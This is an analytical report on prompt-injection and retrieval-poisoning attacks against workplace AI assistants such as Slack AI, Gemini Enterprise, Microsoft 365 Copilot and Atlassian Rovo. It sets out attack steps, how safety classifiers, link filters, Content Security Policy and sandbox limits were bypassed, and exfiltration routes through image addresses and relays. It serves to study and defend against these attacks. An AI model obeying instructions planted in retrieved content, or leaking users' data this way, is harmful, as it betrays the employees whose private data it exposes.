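
Experiments outside any commercial product suggest that false text can often succeed without Eve's added instruction. In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), the attacker chooses a question and a false answer, then adds a few texts to the collection that the system searches so that it will give that answer. With five such texts per question, in a collection of millions, the system gave the chosen answer 90% of the time. The experiments covered attackers with and without knowledge of the search system's internal workings. The defences the researchers tried were insufficient.

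Five texts about one question might attract attention, so later work has tried to use fewer. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) allows the attacker only one text per question and reports better results than earlier attacks on several datasets. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, also tested a single false document, on a set of short factual questions with a small Llama 2 model. Their method and an earlier poisoning method each succeeded on 58% of the questions. One text therefore seems substantially less reliable than five, though the figures for one and five texts come from different experiments and aren't strictly comparable.

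These false texts probably worked where Eve's plain report didn't partly because they could fill the search results. A search passes only its top few passages to the model, often about five. If planted texts take all five places, the model never receives the genuine passage, so its answer can't mention the conflict. Eve had only one report against Alice's, so Copilot received both.

If this is right, an instruction to show disagreements helps only when a genuine passage also reaches the model. The most exposed questions would be those that no genuine company document answers yet. Suppose the invented company takes on a new supplier on Monday, and an employee asks for the supplier's bank details on Tuesday, before anyone has updated the spreadsheet. If the shared drive contains a forged note with false details, there would be no genuine record to contradict it.

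Old documents can crowd out a current one in the same way, with no attacker involved. Suppose five teams each saved a copy of the two-year-old draft of the payment policy. The copies are nearly identical, so they all score about equally well for a question on approval limits, and together they can push the current policy page out of the results. The model would then receive five sources that all give the same wrong limit. A search system that removes near-duplicates should prevent this, but not if each team has rewritten the old rules in its own words.

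### What a citation shows

A citation can help an employee spot a planted document. If Bob follows the link to Eve's report, he may notice that a saleswoman, not the regional manager, wrote it.

But Bob can't test the sales figures by comparing Copilot's answer with Eve's report, because Copilot took the figures from that report. The comparison can show whether an assistant has misquoted its source or invented a claim. To find out whether the source is right, he needs evidence that doesn't depend on it, such as the accounts or a call to Alice.

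An answer that cites several documents isn't necessarily more reliable, because one may repeat figures copied from another. If Bob has already put Eve's invented figures into his memo, a colleague's later search may cite both the report and the memo, which looks like confirmation from two people. Two sources confirm each other only if their authors got the information separately, and a list of links doesn't show whether they did.

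The citation can also be wrong. In the two-sided answer that RoyChowdhury and colleagues print, the links are swapped, so Alice's report is cited for Eve's figures. This may only be a slip in the paper, but an assistant that made the same mistake would send Bob to question the wrong colleague.

### The Slack AI case of August 2024

PromptArmor found a flaw of this kind in Slack AI, an assistant that answers questions using a company's Slack messages. The attacker needed an account in the same Slack workspace as the victim. In PromptArmor's demonstration, a developer had stored an API key, a password that programs use, in a private channel with no other members. The attacker created a public channel, also with no other members, and posted instructions there for any AI system that might read them.

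When the developer asked Slack AI for his key, it retrieved his private note and the attacker's public message. It then followed the attacker's instructions and replied with a false error message and a link. The link contained the key, so clicking it would have sent the key to the attacker, who had never had access to the private channel.

The developer would have struggled to find the cause, because Slack AI cited only his own private channel and the attacker's message didn't appear on the first page of search results. In a second demonstration, which used a phishing link instead of stealing a key, the assistant did cite the attacker's channel. PromptArmor concluded that the citations were "fairly stochastic", meaning that chance could determine whether a source was cited.

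PromptArmor reported the flaw on August 14, 2024. Five days later Slack replied that the evidence was insufficient. It explained that every member of a workspace can search and view messages in public channels, and said, "This is intended behavior." Slack was right that the developer was allowed to read the attacker's message. But PromptArmor's complaint was that a message anyone in the company could have written had determined what the assistant did with a private one.

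PromptArmor published its findings on August 20. Slack (2024) announced a day later that it had deployed a patch on the 20th and had no evidence of unauthorized access to customer data. It said the problem arose "under very limited and specific circumstances". SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing* reports that Salesforce, Slack's owner, didn't directly confirm that the patch fixed the flaw PromptArmor had described. But Slack's announcement referred to a researcher's post of August 20, so both almost certainly concerned the same flaw.

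### GeminiJack

In 2025 the security company Noma Security found a flaw in Google's Gemini Enterprise that required neither an account in the victim's company nor a click. Noma called it GeminiJack. The attack went through these steps, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*:

1. The attacker wrote an ordinary-looking Google document, calendar event or email that contained hidden instructions for Gemini.
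2. He shared the document with an employee, or sent her the invitation or email. She didn't have to open it.
3. Some time later the employee ran a routine search on a related subject, and Gemini retrieved the attacker's text along with the company's own.
4. Gemini treated the hidden instructions as valid and searched the company's data again, this time for terms that the attacker had chosen.
5. It put the results into the address of an image in its answer, and the employee's browser sent them to the attacker's server when it loaded the image.

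In Noma's example, an attacker could share a document about budgets without the employee receiving a notification. SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data* reports that the employee would still have got the budget information she asked for, so she would have had little reason to suspect anything. Meanwhile, the hidden instructions could have made Gemini collect documents containing words such as "confidential" or "salary".

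As in the Slack case, the attack did not require any permission check to fail. The attacker had shared the document with the employee, and Gemini searched only data it was authorized to use. Noma places the weakness at the trust boundary between user-controlled content and the model's processing of instructions.

The fourth step made GeminiJack considerably more dangerous than the Slack flaw as PromptArmor demonstrated it. Slack AI leaked a key that the developer had just asked for, whereas Gemini ran a search the employee hadn't requested, on unrelated subjects, so a question about budgets could have exposed legal correspondence. How much an attacker could take depended on which systems the company had connected. Noma, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, explains that administrators choose these sources in advance and that the system then has "persistent access" to them for every question.

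A company could have blocked documents shared from outside, but an attacker could still have used an email or a calendar invitation, which few companies can refuse from strangers.

Noma told Google about the flaw in June 2025, according to most reports, though SecurityWeek gives May. Google confirmed receipt in August and worked with Noma on a fix. The two had resolved the issue by November, according to SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise*, and Noma published its report on December 8. Noma sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in making them sound serious, but Google confirmed to SecurityWeek that Noma's description was accurate and that it had mitigated the flaw. Noma's evidence was a video demonstration, not a theft from a real company.

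For the fix, Google altered the connection between its two affected products, Gemini Enterprise and Vertex AI Search, and the systems that index and retrieve documents for them. Vertex AI Search, a Google Cloud service that companies use to build their own search tools, had the same flaw. Google has since separated it completely from Gemini Enterprise, and it no longer uses the same model-driven workflows.

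Outsiders can't easily judge how thorough the fix is. According to Noma's report, it addresses the core problem, the confusion of instructions with content. But Sasi Levi, who leads security research at Noma, told SC Media that Google hadn't disclosed the technical details and that Noma didn't know what had changed. Noma can presumably tell that its own attack no longer works, but not whether a differently worded document would also fail. It expects more attacks of this type.

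### Would a search find the planted text?

One might object that this assumes the hardest step, which is getting the search to retrieve the attacker's document. A large company has millions of documents, and a search passes only a handful of passages to the model. An attacker doesn't know exactly what an employee will ask, so the search will probably never select a passage from his document.

Researchers had mostly avoided this problem. Chang and colleagues, at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, note that earlier experiments were usually designed so that the model would see the malicious text, for example by placing it in the latest email and having the user ask about that email. Such a test measures what the model does with the text once it has it, but not whether a search would have found it.

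Chang and colleagues also tested the search, using 11 standard collections of 26,000 to 8.8 million documents each, on subjects from finance to medicine. For each collection they took 100 questions, added one malicious text per question, and counted how often that text ranked in the top five results. Malicious texts with nothing added to help the search find them never reached the top five in any collection. So the objection holds for instructions that an attacker puts in a document store without such help.

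The researchers then added a short text, usually about ten words or word fragments, which software had optimized to match the question. With this addition, the search returned the malicious text almost every time in most collections. In the two hardest collections, a slightly longer addition typically raised the rate above 80%. Preparing the added text cost as little as $0.21 per question.

The size of the collection made no visible difference. What mattered was how many good genuine answers the malicious text had to compete with. If *s*(*p*) is the similarity between the question and a planted passage *p*, and *s*₅ is the similarity between the question and the fifth-best genuine passage, then *p* gets into the top five when

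*s*(*p*) > *s*₅

In a medical collection where *s*₅ averaged about 0.64, the attack always succeeded. In the largest collection, *s*₅ averaged about 0.82 for questions where the attack failed and 0.75 for questions where it succeeded. So even if a company has millions of documents, a question that only two or three of them address has little protection. A question about the payment policy, which dozens of pages discuss, is probably safer than one about a supplier who joined last week.

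Chang and colleagues also tested whether a retrieved text could cause damage. They took one user's mail from the Enron collection, a public archive of the bankrupt energy company's email, and had a model write ten questions the user might often ask. They planted one malicious email for each question and gave OpenAI's GPT-4o tools to search the mail, send messages and run programs.

The results depended heavily on the task and on how the system was arranged. When GPT-4o worked alone, the planted email got it to run a program that stole the user's login keys in only 2% to 4% of runs, but got it to send a fraudulent link to all the user's contacts in more than 90%. When several copies of the model divided the work, the key theft succeeded in up to 80% of runs. The researchers suspect that the copy running the programs accepted the code because it came from another copy. The copy running the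 programs received neither the email nor the user's question, so it had no way to detect that the code came from a stranger.

Simple defences did little to stop the attacker's texts from being retrieved. Rewording the user's question before the search reduced the retrieval rate by less than ten percentage points for most collections, and did not reduce it at all when the attacker had prepared for several wordings. A filter for unnatural text detected the optimized texts at first, but failed once the researchers adapted them.

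These figures don't measure how often such an attack would succeed against Copilot or Gemini Enterprise. The attacker has to guess the question, at least roughly, though this may not be hard, since employees in every company ask how to claim travel expenses. He also needs a good idea of which embedding model the search uses. OpenAI's model retrieved the text only 10% of the time when the addition was optimized for one small open model, though additions optimized for OpenAI's model worked about 74% of the time on average across the models tested. The tests also used GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

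The experiments also covered only searches that rank passages by similarity of meaning. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test searches that also match keywords or use another model to re-order the results. They say either might weaken the attack. Many workplace products do one or both. The optimized addition is often a meaningless string, so a model that re-orders results by reading them could plausibly rank the passage low.

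However, an attacker may not need an optimized string. The malicious texts that the searches never found were generic instructions unrelated to the question. But the attacker's Slack message named the key that the developer was going to ask for, and Noma's document was about budgets. A text that is plainly about the right subject can appear in the results because it is relevant, and a re-ordering model would not obviously move it down.

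## EchoLeak and ReLeak: instructions in an email from outside

An outsider who knows an employee's email address can send her text that her company's assistant will search. In June 2025, a team of researchers showed that such an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send the employee's private data to a stranger's server. They named this attack EchoLeak. In December 2026, the same team showed three more attacks of this kind, which they named ReLeak. The team began as Aim Labs, the research department of the security company Aim Security. Cato Networks, a network security company, bought Aim in September 2025, and the team is now called Cato AI Labs.

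Microsoft finished fixing EchoLeak more than a year before the team reported the first ReLeak flaw, so we can see unusually directly from the two disclosures what the fixes achieved.

### From an unopened email to an outward request

Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Fortune (2025) that he and his colleagues spent about three months working out how Copilot functions internally. Aim's own report, *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'* (Ravia, 2025), whose title Willison reused for his post about it, describes the attack they found:

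1. The attacker sent an employee an email that contained instructions for Copilot. She didn't have to open it.
2. Some time later she asked Copilot about an everyday subject. Its search covered her mailbox, files, SharePoint sites and Teams chats, and it retrieved part of the email along with the company's own documents.
3. The model followed the email's instructions and picked out the most sensitive information it had received.
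4. It put that information into the address of an image in its answer.
5. Her browser requested the image from a Microsoft server, which passed the request on to the attacker's server.

The attack was zero-click, but the employee still had to use Copilot. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study that draws on Aim's report, assumes that she asks it a question at least occasionally.

In the second step, the search had to retrieve the attacker's email from among all the company's other content. Aim expected that an email on a single subject would rarely be retrieved, because few questions would closely match it. The researchers sent one very long email covering many subjects employees ask about, such as taking leave. If Copilot's search scored the email chunk by chunk, each part could match a different question. The researchers didn't know which embedding model Copilot used, and didn't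 need to for this approach.

Aim reports that Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics but does not say how often, so it is unclear how many emails a real attacker would have had to send. Still, the result supports the suspicion that planted text can get into search results simply by being about the right subject.

The data an attacker could take depended largely on what the employee asked. According to Aim, it could include the chat history, the documents Copilot had fetched for her, and details loaded in advance, such as her name and her company's. If the finance employee asked about a supplier, the attacker might get its bank details. If she asked about annual leave, he might get little beyond the leave policy and her earlier chat. Reddy and Gujral say that the email could also make Copilot fetch internal files, but Aim's report, their main source, claims only the theft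 of data already in the model's context.

### The defences that failed

Microsoft had placed several defences along this route. The first was the XPIA classifier, a program trained to separate attacks from harmless text. XPIA stands for "cross-prompt injection attack", Microsoft's term for indirect prompt injection. The classifier should have stopped the email before the text reached the model, but it let the email through.

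Aim blames this partly on a lack of good training data, because injections can take almost any subject, tone or language. Microsoft also can't simply make the classifier stricter, because that would block more legitimate mail. At a company that receives 100,000 emails a day, a classifier that wrongly blocked one in a thousand would keep 100 harmless emails a day out of Copilot's answers.

The next defence was link redaction, in which Copilot removed external links and image addresses from its answers before the user saw them. This should have prevented both the one-click and zero-click versions of the theft, but the software recognized only some of the ways to write a link or an image, so the attacker's address stayed in the answer.

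The remaining defense was the Content Security Policy, the list of sources from which the browser may load images. It blocked an image that came directly from the attacker's server. But the list had more than two dozen entries, and the researchers searched the permitted domains for a server that would forward a request to an outside address. They first found one in SharePoint, but it worked only if the employee accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. They then found one in Teams that required no action from her.

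The email's instructions also made Copilot omit the email from its citations. Reddy and Gujral note that the employee would have seen nothing more suspicious than a broken image or link. Checking the cited sources, which might have exposed a planted sales report, would not have led her to the email.

Several defences in a row ought to be much stronger than one. If each of three defences missed one attack in ten, and their misses were independent, an attack would get past all three with probability

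0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

That estimate fits an attacker who sends one untested email. A team that studies the product for three months can work on one defence at a time, keeping each solution while it looks for the next. Once it can get past all three, its attack may succeed far more often than one time in a thousand.

Aim says it knows of no setting an administrator could have used to prevent the attack. Tighter permissions could still have reduced the damage, since Copilot can't retrieve documents for an employee who isn't allowed to open them.

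Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft completed the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft made the repair on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The flaw became public on June 11 as CVE-2025-32711, its number in a shared catalogue of security flaws. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports that Microsoft rated it "Critical", with a score of 9.3 out of 10 on CVSS, a standard severity scale. The score reflects how easily someone could use a flaw and how much harm would follow, but not how often anyone has used it.

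### Is "LLM scope violation" a new kind of flaw?

Aim introduced the term "LLM scope violation" for what happened in the third step. The term means that instructions from an untrusted source make a model use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. Aim says this breaks the principle of least privilege, which is that each part of a system should have only the access it needs. An email from outside shouldn't have access to the company's documents, so the model shouldn't let instructions in the email affect how it uses them.

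Aim argues for the new term by analogy with an older kind of flaw, the buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data than a piece of memory can hold and overwrites whatever is next to it. In one type, the stack overflow, the overwritten memory includes the program's record of what to do next. Engineers developed a specific defence against stack overflows called the stack canary. The program stores a known value beside the record and stops if that value has changed. Aim hopes that a precise name for attacks such as EchoLeak will similarly lead to precise defences.

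"Scope violation" is a narrower term than "indirect prompt injection", which also covers attacks that need no private data, such as an outsider's email that makes the assistant display a phishing link or repeat a false bank account number. An attack is a scope violation only when the email makes the model draw on the company's own information. This distinction suggests that software could look for cases where outside text has determined what happens to the company's data, without having to recognize malicious wording.

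However, the definition is hard to turn into a working test. Suppose the finance employee asks whether a supplier's emailed invoice matches the company's purchase order. To answer, the model has to compare an outsider's text with an internal document, which nobody would call an attack. But Aim also writes that an email from outside "should not be able to relate to privileged data". Taken literally, that would rule out the comparison.

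The innocent case differs from the attack because the employee's question, rather than the email, caused the model to use the internal document. An ordinary language model produces no reliable record of which text caused which action. A stack canary detects an overflow because the overflow changes a particular value in memory, but no such value changes in a prompt when a model follows the wrong instruction. Consent is also difficult to check because the employee never explicitly agrees to each document that a search retrieves for her.

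Aim's own report gives good reasons to doubt its claim that scope violations are a new threat unique to AI applications. It classifies EchoLeak primarily as an indirect prompt injection and compares the model to a highly privileged program that a less privileged program uses to reach protected resources. This is the confused deputy problem, which was familiar long before language models. Willison describes EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks that had already appeared in a dozen products. The Slack AI flaw of 2024 also fits Aim's definition of a scope violation, since a stranger's message determined what the assistant did with a developer's private key.

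"LLM scope violation" is therefore best understood as a name for an important type of indirect prompt injection that misuses private data. Aim had a commercial interest in presenting it as something larger, because the same report advertises Aim's protection against scope violations.

EchoLeak showed that this type of attack could work in conditions much less favourable to the attacker than those of the Slack demonstration. The attacker needed no account in the company's workspace, the victim didn't have to click anything, and the attack got past several defences in a major product. Reddy and Gujral go too far in calling such attacks largely theoretical before EchoLeak because no one had confirmed a real breach. By that standard EchoLeak was theoretical too, since the researchers demonstrated it themselves and no one has reported a theft with it.

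### Three more ways out of Copilot

On December 3, 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presented three new zero-click attacks on Copilot from Cato AI Labs. This time the researchers used AI agents to write and test malicious prompts, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

All three attacks began like EchoLeak. An employee received an email and left it unopened, Copilot processed it while handling a normal request, and Microsoft's XPIA protections failed to stop the instructions. Unlike in EchoLeak, the instructions could make Copilot retrieve other information the employee had access to. As in GeminiJack, the attacker therefore depended less on what the employee asked.

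The attacks sent data out by different routes. The first used an image, as EchoLeak had. Copilot put private data into the image's address, the browser loaded the image, and Bing, Microsoft's search engine, forwarded the data to the attacker's server. SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise* reports that Bing had already served as a relay in SearchLeak, an earlier attack that began with a click on a link. Bing was also an obvious relay to try because its domain appears in the list of permitted image sources that Aim published in 2025.

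In the second attack, Copilot created a file containing a link with the private data in its address. It saved the file in OneDrive or SharePoint, where one of Microsoft's background services visited the link and so delivered the data. This worked with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. Pravda.ru's *Ваш рабочий ИИ молча пересылает секреты* reports that in the researchers' tests the requests arrived one to eight minutes after the chat ended, although nobody had opened the file. Cloud services commonly visit links to build previews or look for malware, so an administrator wouldn't necessarily find such a request strange.

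The request came from Microsoft's servers, so the browser's Content Security Policy couldn't have stopped this theft. The employee couldn't have stopped it by closing the chat, either.

The third attack used the code interpreter, which lets Copilot write and run small programs, for example to analyse a spreadsheet. These programs run in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to limit what they can reach. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* points out that Microsoft's documentation said the sandbox blocked outgoing network traffic. But the researchers got around the restrictions and had a Python program send private data directly to an outside server. According to a Japanese report carried by Head Topics (2026), Microsoft had closed another way out of the sandbox in April 2026, after the data security company Rubrik showed with an attack called ChatMate that hidden instructions in a document could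 connect an outsider to the victim's Copilot.

Here are the four flaws, with the date of each patch and its severity score.

| Flaw | What sent the data to the outsider | Patched | CVSS score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, CVE-2025-32711 | A Teams server, after the browser requested an image | May 2025 | 9.3 |
| ReLeak, CVE-2026-124115 | Bing, after the browser requested an image | November 15, 2026 | Not public in early December 2026 |
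| ReLeak, CVE-2026-124132 | A background service that visited a link in a generated file | November 11, 2026 | Not public in early December 2026 |
| ReLeak, CVE-2026-78501 | A program running in Copilot's sandbox | September 17, 2026 | 8.6 |

Cato reported the three ReLeak flaws between July 29 and August 20, 2026. Microsoft therefore took between four and seven weeks to patch the sandbox, and between twelve and sixteen weeks to fix the other two flaws. The EchoLeak repair took about four months. Microsoft may have become somewhat faster, but four flaws of different kinds are too few to establish a trend.

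The sandbox flaw's score of 8.6 falls in the "High" range, one step below EchoLeak's. When Infosecurity Magazine wrote about ReLeak's other two numbers, the public catalogue still listed them as "reserved", without details, so the sandbox flaw's score isn't enough to judge whether ReLeak as a whole was less serious than EchoLeak.

The researchers didn't demonstrate all three attacks together, but that hardly makes them less dangerous, since an attacker needs only one to work. A combined attack would mainly have shown whether a single email could switch to another channel after Microsoft blocked the first.

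Infosecurity Magazine's account also gives no success rates, which matter more here than they did for EchoLeak. AI agents can easily try many prompts, so a successful one may have come after thousands of failures. A real attacker with similar agents could search the same way, but would need somewhere to test prompts, such as their own Copilot subscription.

### What the repairs changed

After EchoLeak, Microsoft blocked one address and, according to Reddy and Gujral, also began removing certain links and embedded images from incoming outside content. They add that Microsoft reportedly gave customers options to exclude outside messages from some of Copilot's work. ReLeak shows weaknesses that remained after these changes.

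| Part of the attack | Closed after EchoLeak | Still open in summer 2026 | Why the repair didn't cover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting instructions to the model | Some links and images in incoming mail | Instructions written as ordinary text | The classifier has to recognize each new wording |
| Sending data through an image | The route through Teams | A route through Bing | The browser trusts many Microsoft domains, and each may contain a server that forwards requests |
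| Sending data through a file | Nothing, because EchoLeak didn't use files | A background service that visited links | The request never passes through the browser |
| Sending data through a program | Nothing, because EchoLeak didn't run code | A gap in the sandbox's network restrictions | The sandbox has its own network controls |
| The model's response to instructions | No dependable barrier | The model still followed an outsider's instructions | Closing a channel doesn't change how the model treats retrieved text |

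All four attacks share the cause in the last row. Repairing single channels was worthwhile because each repair removed a proven way to steal data. But a model that still follows an outsider's instructions can send data out through any other channel it has.

The arithmetic is much less favourable here than for several defences along one route. An attacker on a single route has to get past every defence, whereas an attacker with several routes has to find only one that is open. If Microsoft has a probability *p* of having properly closed each of *n* independent channels, the probability that all of them are closed is

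*p*ⁿ

With *p* = 0.95, this is 95% for one channel, about 86% for three and about 60% for ten. The figures are invented, and real channels aren't fully independent, since one team may make the same mistake in two places. But the calculation shows why data can become easier to steal from a product as developers add features, even if they secure each one carefully. Creating files and running code are useful features for employees, but each gave ReLeak a channel that bypassed the browser.

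To deal with the cause, Reddy and Gujral recommend separating outside text from the company's own documents within the prompt and telling the model never to follow commands in the outside text. They say a hard separation could have blocked EchoLeak. That may be right for the particular email Aim sent, but they didn't test it, and a model may still follow commands in text that the prompt marks as outside.

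A company could separate outside email from internal documents more firmly by never giving the model both at the same time. An injected instruction could then reach only other outside text, but the finance employee could no longer ask whether the supplier's invoice matches the purchase order.

### The charge of "too little progress"

Cato's researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. They acknowledged that Microsoft's defences had developed, but said that as Copilot gains more ways to act, the same weakness gains "more ways out".

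Microsoft had patched all three flaws before Cato published them, and it made the details of the sandbox flaw public. Infosecurity Magazine calls this response prompt but prints no answer from Microsoft to the charge.

The charge is right about the cause. About fourteen months after the EchoLeak repair, an email from a stranger could still control what Copilot did with private data, and the classifier meant to prevent this had failed again. The Bing route is especially hard to excuse, because EchoLeak had shown that a forwarding server on a permitted domain defeats the Content Security Policy, and Bing was on the published list of permitted domains. Microsoft could have checked every service on that list for the same behaviour.

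The evidence is weaker on whether Copilot had become harder to attack. A successful demonstration proves that at least one attack works, but it doesn't show whether the product stops half of all attempts or 99.9% of them. Cato also had AI agents for its second investigation, so in 2026 it may have found flaws that it would have missed with 2025 methods. Cato sells AI security, so it also benefits from a pessimistic conclusion.

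To measure the change fairly, someone would have to run the same large set of malicious emails against the Copilot of May 2025 and that of summer 2026, and count how often private data reached an outside server. Outsiders can't do this now, because Microsoft runs Copilot on its own servers and replaces the old version when it updates the product. Microsoft may have kept enough test results to make the comparison. Even a large drop in that count wouldn't fully answer Cato, since a determined attacker doesn't choose emails at random, but the comparison would show whether ordinary attackers now face a harder task.

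### No known thefts

No one has reported that criminals used EchoLeak or any of the ReLeak flaws. Aim knew of no affected customers in 2025, and its report says Microsoft had confirmed that there were none. Reddy and Gujral make the weaker claim that Microsoft had found no evidence of real attacks.

For ReLeak, the assurance seems to come from Cato, which said only that it wasn't aware of any affected customers. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) attributes it to Microsoft in its summary but to Cato in its body. The attribution to Cato agrees with Infosecurity Magazine's and is probably correct.

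Microsoft is in a much better position than Cato to give this assurance, because in EchoLeak, and in the ReLeak attacks that used Bing and the background service, the stolen data would have left through Microsoft's servers. If Microsoft kept records of those requests, it could search them for private data being sent to unfamiliar addresses. Cato had no comparable view of other companies' Copilot traffic.

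A customer would have found the attacks even harder to detect. Investigators usually look for malicious software, a sign-in from an unusual place or an account opening files it shouldn't. These attacks required none of these, because Copilot read everything with the employee's own rights. The attacker's email might still be in the employee's mailbox, but an investigator would need a reason to pick it out from thousands of others. A generated file with a strange link would be a better clue, if nobody had deleted it.

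Microsoft's statement about EchoLeak is therefore evidence against widespread theft, because a large campaign would have left many similar requests in the company's records. It is weaker evidence against a few thefts from carefully chosen victims. Its strength also depends on how long Microsoft keeps such records and when the flaw first appeared, because a search of recent requests would miss a theft from a year earlier.

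## SearchLeak and RovoBlast: links that ask the question for the user

The email attacks on Copilot worked only if a search retrieved the outsider's text. An outsider can avoid that requirement by writing the question himself. Many assistants accept links that contain a question. Clicking one opens the assistant with the question already filled in, and some products answer it immediately. A manager might use such a link to share a useful search with his team.

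The assistant treats the employee's question as trusted input. When a link fills in the question, the assistant treats that text as trusted too. A model that ignored every instruction in retrieved emails and documents would therefore still follow instructions in the link.

### SearchLeak's three stages

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026), which the data security company published on June 15, describes a one-click attack on the enterprise search in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Suppose the finance employee gets a message with a link to "the supplier's new terms". The link leads to Microsoft's genuine site, so a filter that looks for suspicious domains lets it through. After her click, the theft went through three stages:

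1. Copilot's search page ran the link's text as an instruction. Copilot searched the employee's mailbox and put what it found into the address of an image.
2. Her browser requested the image while Copilot was still writing, before a filter had made the answer safe.
3. The browser's Content Security Policy allowed the request because it went to Bing. A Bing service for looking up pictures then fetched a second address, on the attacker's server, which contained the stolen text.

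The attack needed all three. If the page had used the link's text only as search words, the attacker couldn't have put a chosen image address into the answer. If the filter had run in time, the browser would have shown the image's code as plain text without requesting the image. If Bing hadn't fetched outside addresses, the data would have got no further than Bing, because the Content Security Policy blocked direct requests to the attacker's server.

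Microsoft could therefore have stopped this attack by repairing any one stage. Its June 4 advisory for CVE-2026-42824, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), describes the flaw as fully mitigated and not exploited, with no action required from customers. It doesn't identify which stage Microsoft repaired. Bing still forwarded data in the ReLeak attacks that summer, so Microsoft probably hadn't closed that route in general.

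Varonis demonstrated the attack on the subject line of an email, where some services put one-time security codes. Such codes often stay valid for several minutes, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* (2026), so the attacker would need the employee to click within that time. Older emails and files have no such time limit. Varonis says the attack could also reach her calendar and her files in SharePoint and OneDrive. This is plausible, since Copilot searches all of them with her permissions, but a web address holds a limited amount of text, so stealing a long contract would take many requests.

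Microsoft rated the flaw "Critical" but gave it a CVSS score of only 6.5, which is medium. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) reports that the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, on the assumption that the victim didn't have to do anything, but The Next Web says the database's entry also gives 6.5. The click accounts for the whole difference between the two scores. With Microsoft's other ratings unchanged, the CVSS formula gives about 6.43 if the victim has to act and about 7.48 if she doesn't, which round up to 6.5 and 7.5.

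### An image that loads before the filter runs

Copilot streams its answers, which means that the browser displays the words as the model produces them. Microsoft knew that an answer could contain dangerous code, so it had a filter that wrapped the answer in a block of plain text. But the filter worked on the finished answer, so events happened in this order:

1. The answer streams to the browser, and part of it is the code for an image.
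2. The browser acts on the code and requests the image.
3. The model finishes the answer.
4. The filter runs and turns the image's code into harmless text.

Suppose the whole answer takes ten seconds and the image's code arrives after three. The browser sends its request almost immediately, so the filter runs nearly seven seconds too late. Programmers call this a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which of two processes acts first.

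A filter that recognized more ways of writing a link would have helped against EchoLeak. In SearchLeak, the filter ran after the browser had acted, so it would have failed even if it had recognized every dangerous piece of code. Anyone who checked the finished answer would have found only harmless text.

Software must make output safe before displaying any of it. Varonis recommends cleaning the answer as the browser displays it, not afterwards. The simplest way to do this is to hold back the whole answer until the filter has run, but then the employee looks at an empty page for ten seconds. Cleaning each piece as it arrives avoids this delay but is harder to get right. An image's code may be split between two pieces, so the software has to hold back an unfinished fragment until it can tell what it is. A developer could also build the display so that it never loads outside images from the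 model's text, but employees would then lose some useful pictures.

### Reprompt and RovoBlast

Varonis had already found links that ran questions in Microsoft's consumer Copilot. Its *Reprompt* (January 2026) showed that one click could send a user's personal details to an outside server, which then supplied further instructions after the user had closed the chat. Microsoft fixed the flaw that month. The flaw didn't affect Microsoft 365 Copilot, the business product, so Varonis was surprised that a link could also run instructions in Enterprise Search.

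Atlassian's Rovo had the same flaw. Rovo searches Atlassian's Confluence wiki and Jira task tracker, along with any outside systems that a company connects. The researcher loacker reported in *One-Click Data Exfiltration via rovoChatPrompt URL Parameter (Confluence / Rovo)* that a link could load a question into Rovo's chat, and that Rovo ran it as though the signed-in user had typed it. Varonis named the flaw RovoBlast.

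Atlassian received the report on November 4, 2025 through Bugcrowd, a service that handles rewards for finding security flaws. It accepted the report on January 6, 2026, rated it P2 (the second-highest of Bugcrowd's five priority levels), and paid $6,000. Atlassian fixed the flaw on July 8, eight months after receiving the report.

RovoBlast was simpler than SearchLeak because Rovo could open outside web addresses itself. In Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026), the data leaves through ResearchAgent, a built-in tool that browses websites over several steps without further approval. The attacker didn't need a filter that acted too late or a relay such as Bing. Rovo also didn't warn the user, ask for confirmation or mark the chat as started by a link. Since ResearchAgent could do everything in a single run, the records would have looked much like ordinary research, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers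 Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* points out.

The link didn't have to name the victim's company, because Atlassian sent each user to her own default organization. An attacker could therefore have sent the same link to employees of many companies.

loacker recorded a video in which Rovo leaked a private API key from a Confluence page. The report says that the same technique also worked on Jira and on data that Rovo reached through connectors to SharePoint and Outlook. If the finance employee's company had connected Outlook to Rovo, a flaw in Atlassian's product could have exposed her Microsoft email, with no fault in Microsoft's own software.

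The evidence for other systems is weaker. Varonis asked Rovo which sources it could read, and Rovo's list included Slack, Google Workspace and databases. But a model's description of its own access isn't a test of that access. Varonis also notes that Rovo can connect to more than 50 platforms, but this is the number available to customers, not the number a typical company has connected.

Atlassian's fix stopped crafted links from running an outsider's instructions. It isn't clear that Atlassian also limited Rovo's ability to open outside addresses. The Hacker News (2026) reports that PromptArmor used a separate flaw to get data out of Rovo, with instructions hidden in an uploaded file, and that PromptArmor described this flaw as still unfixed on August 5.

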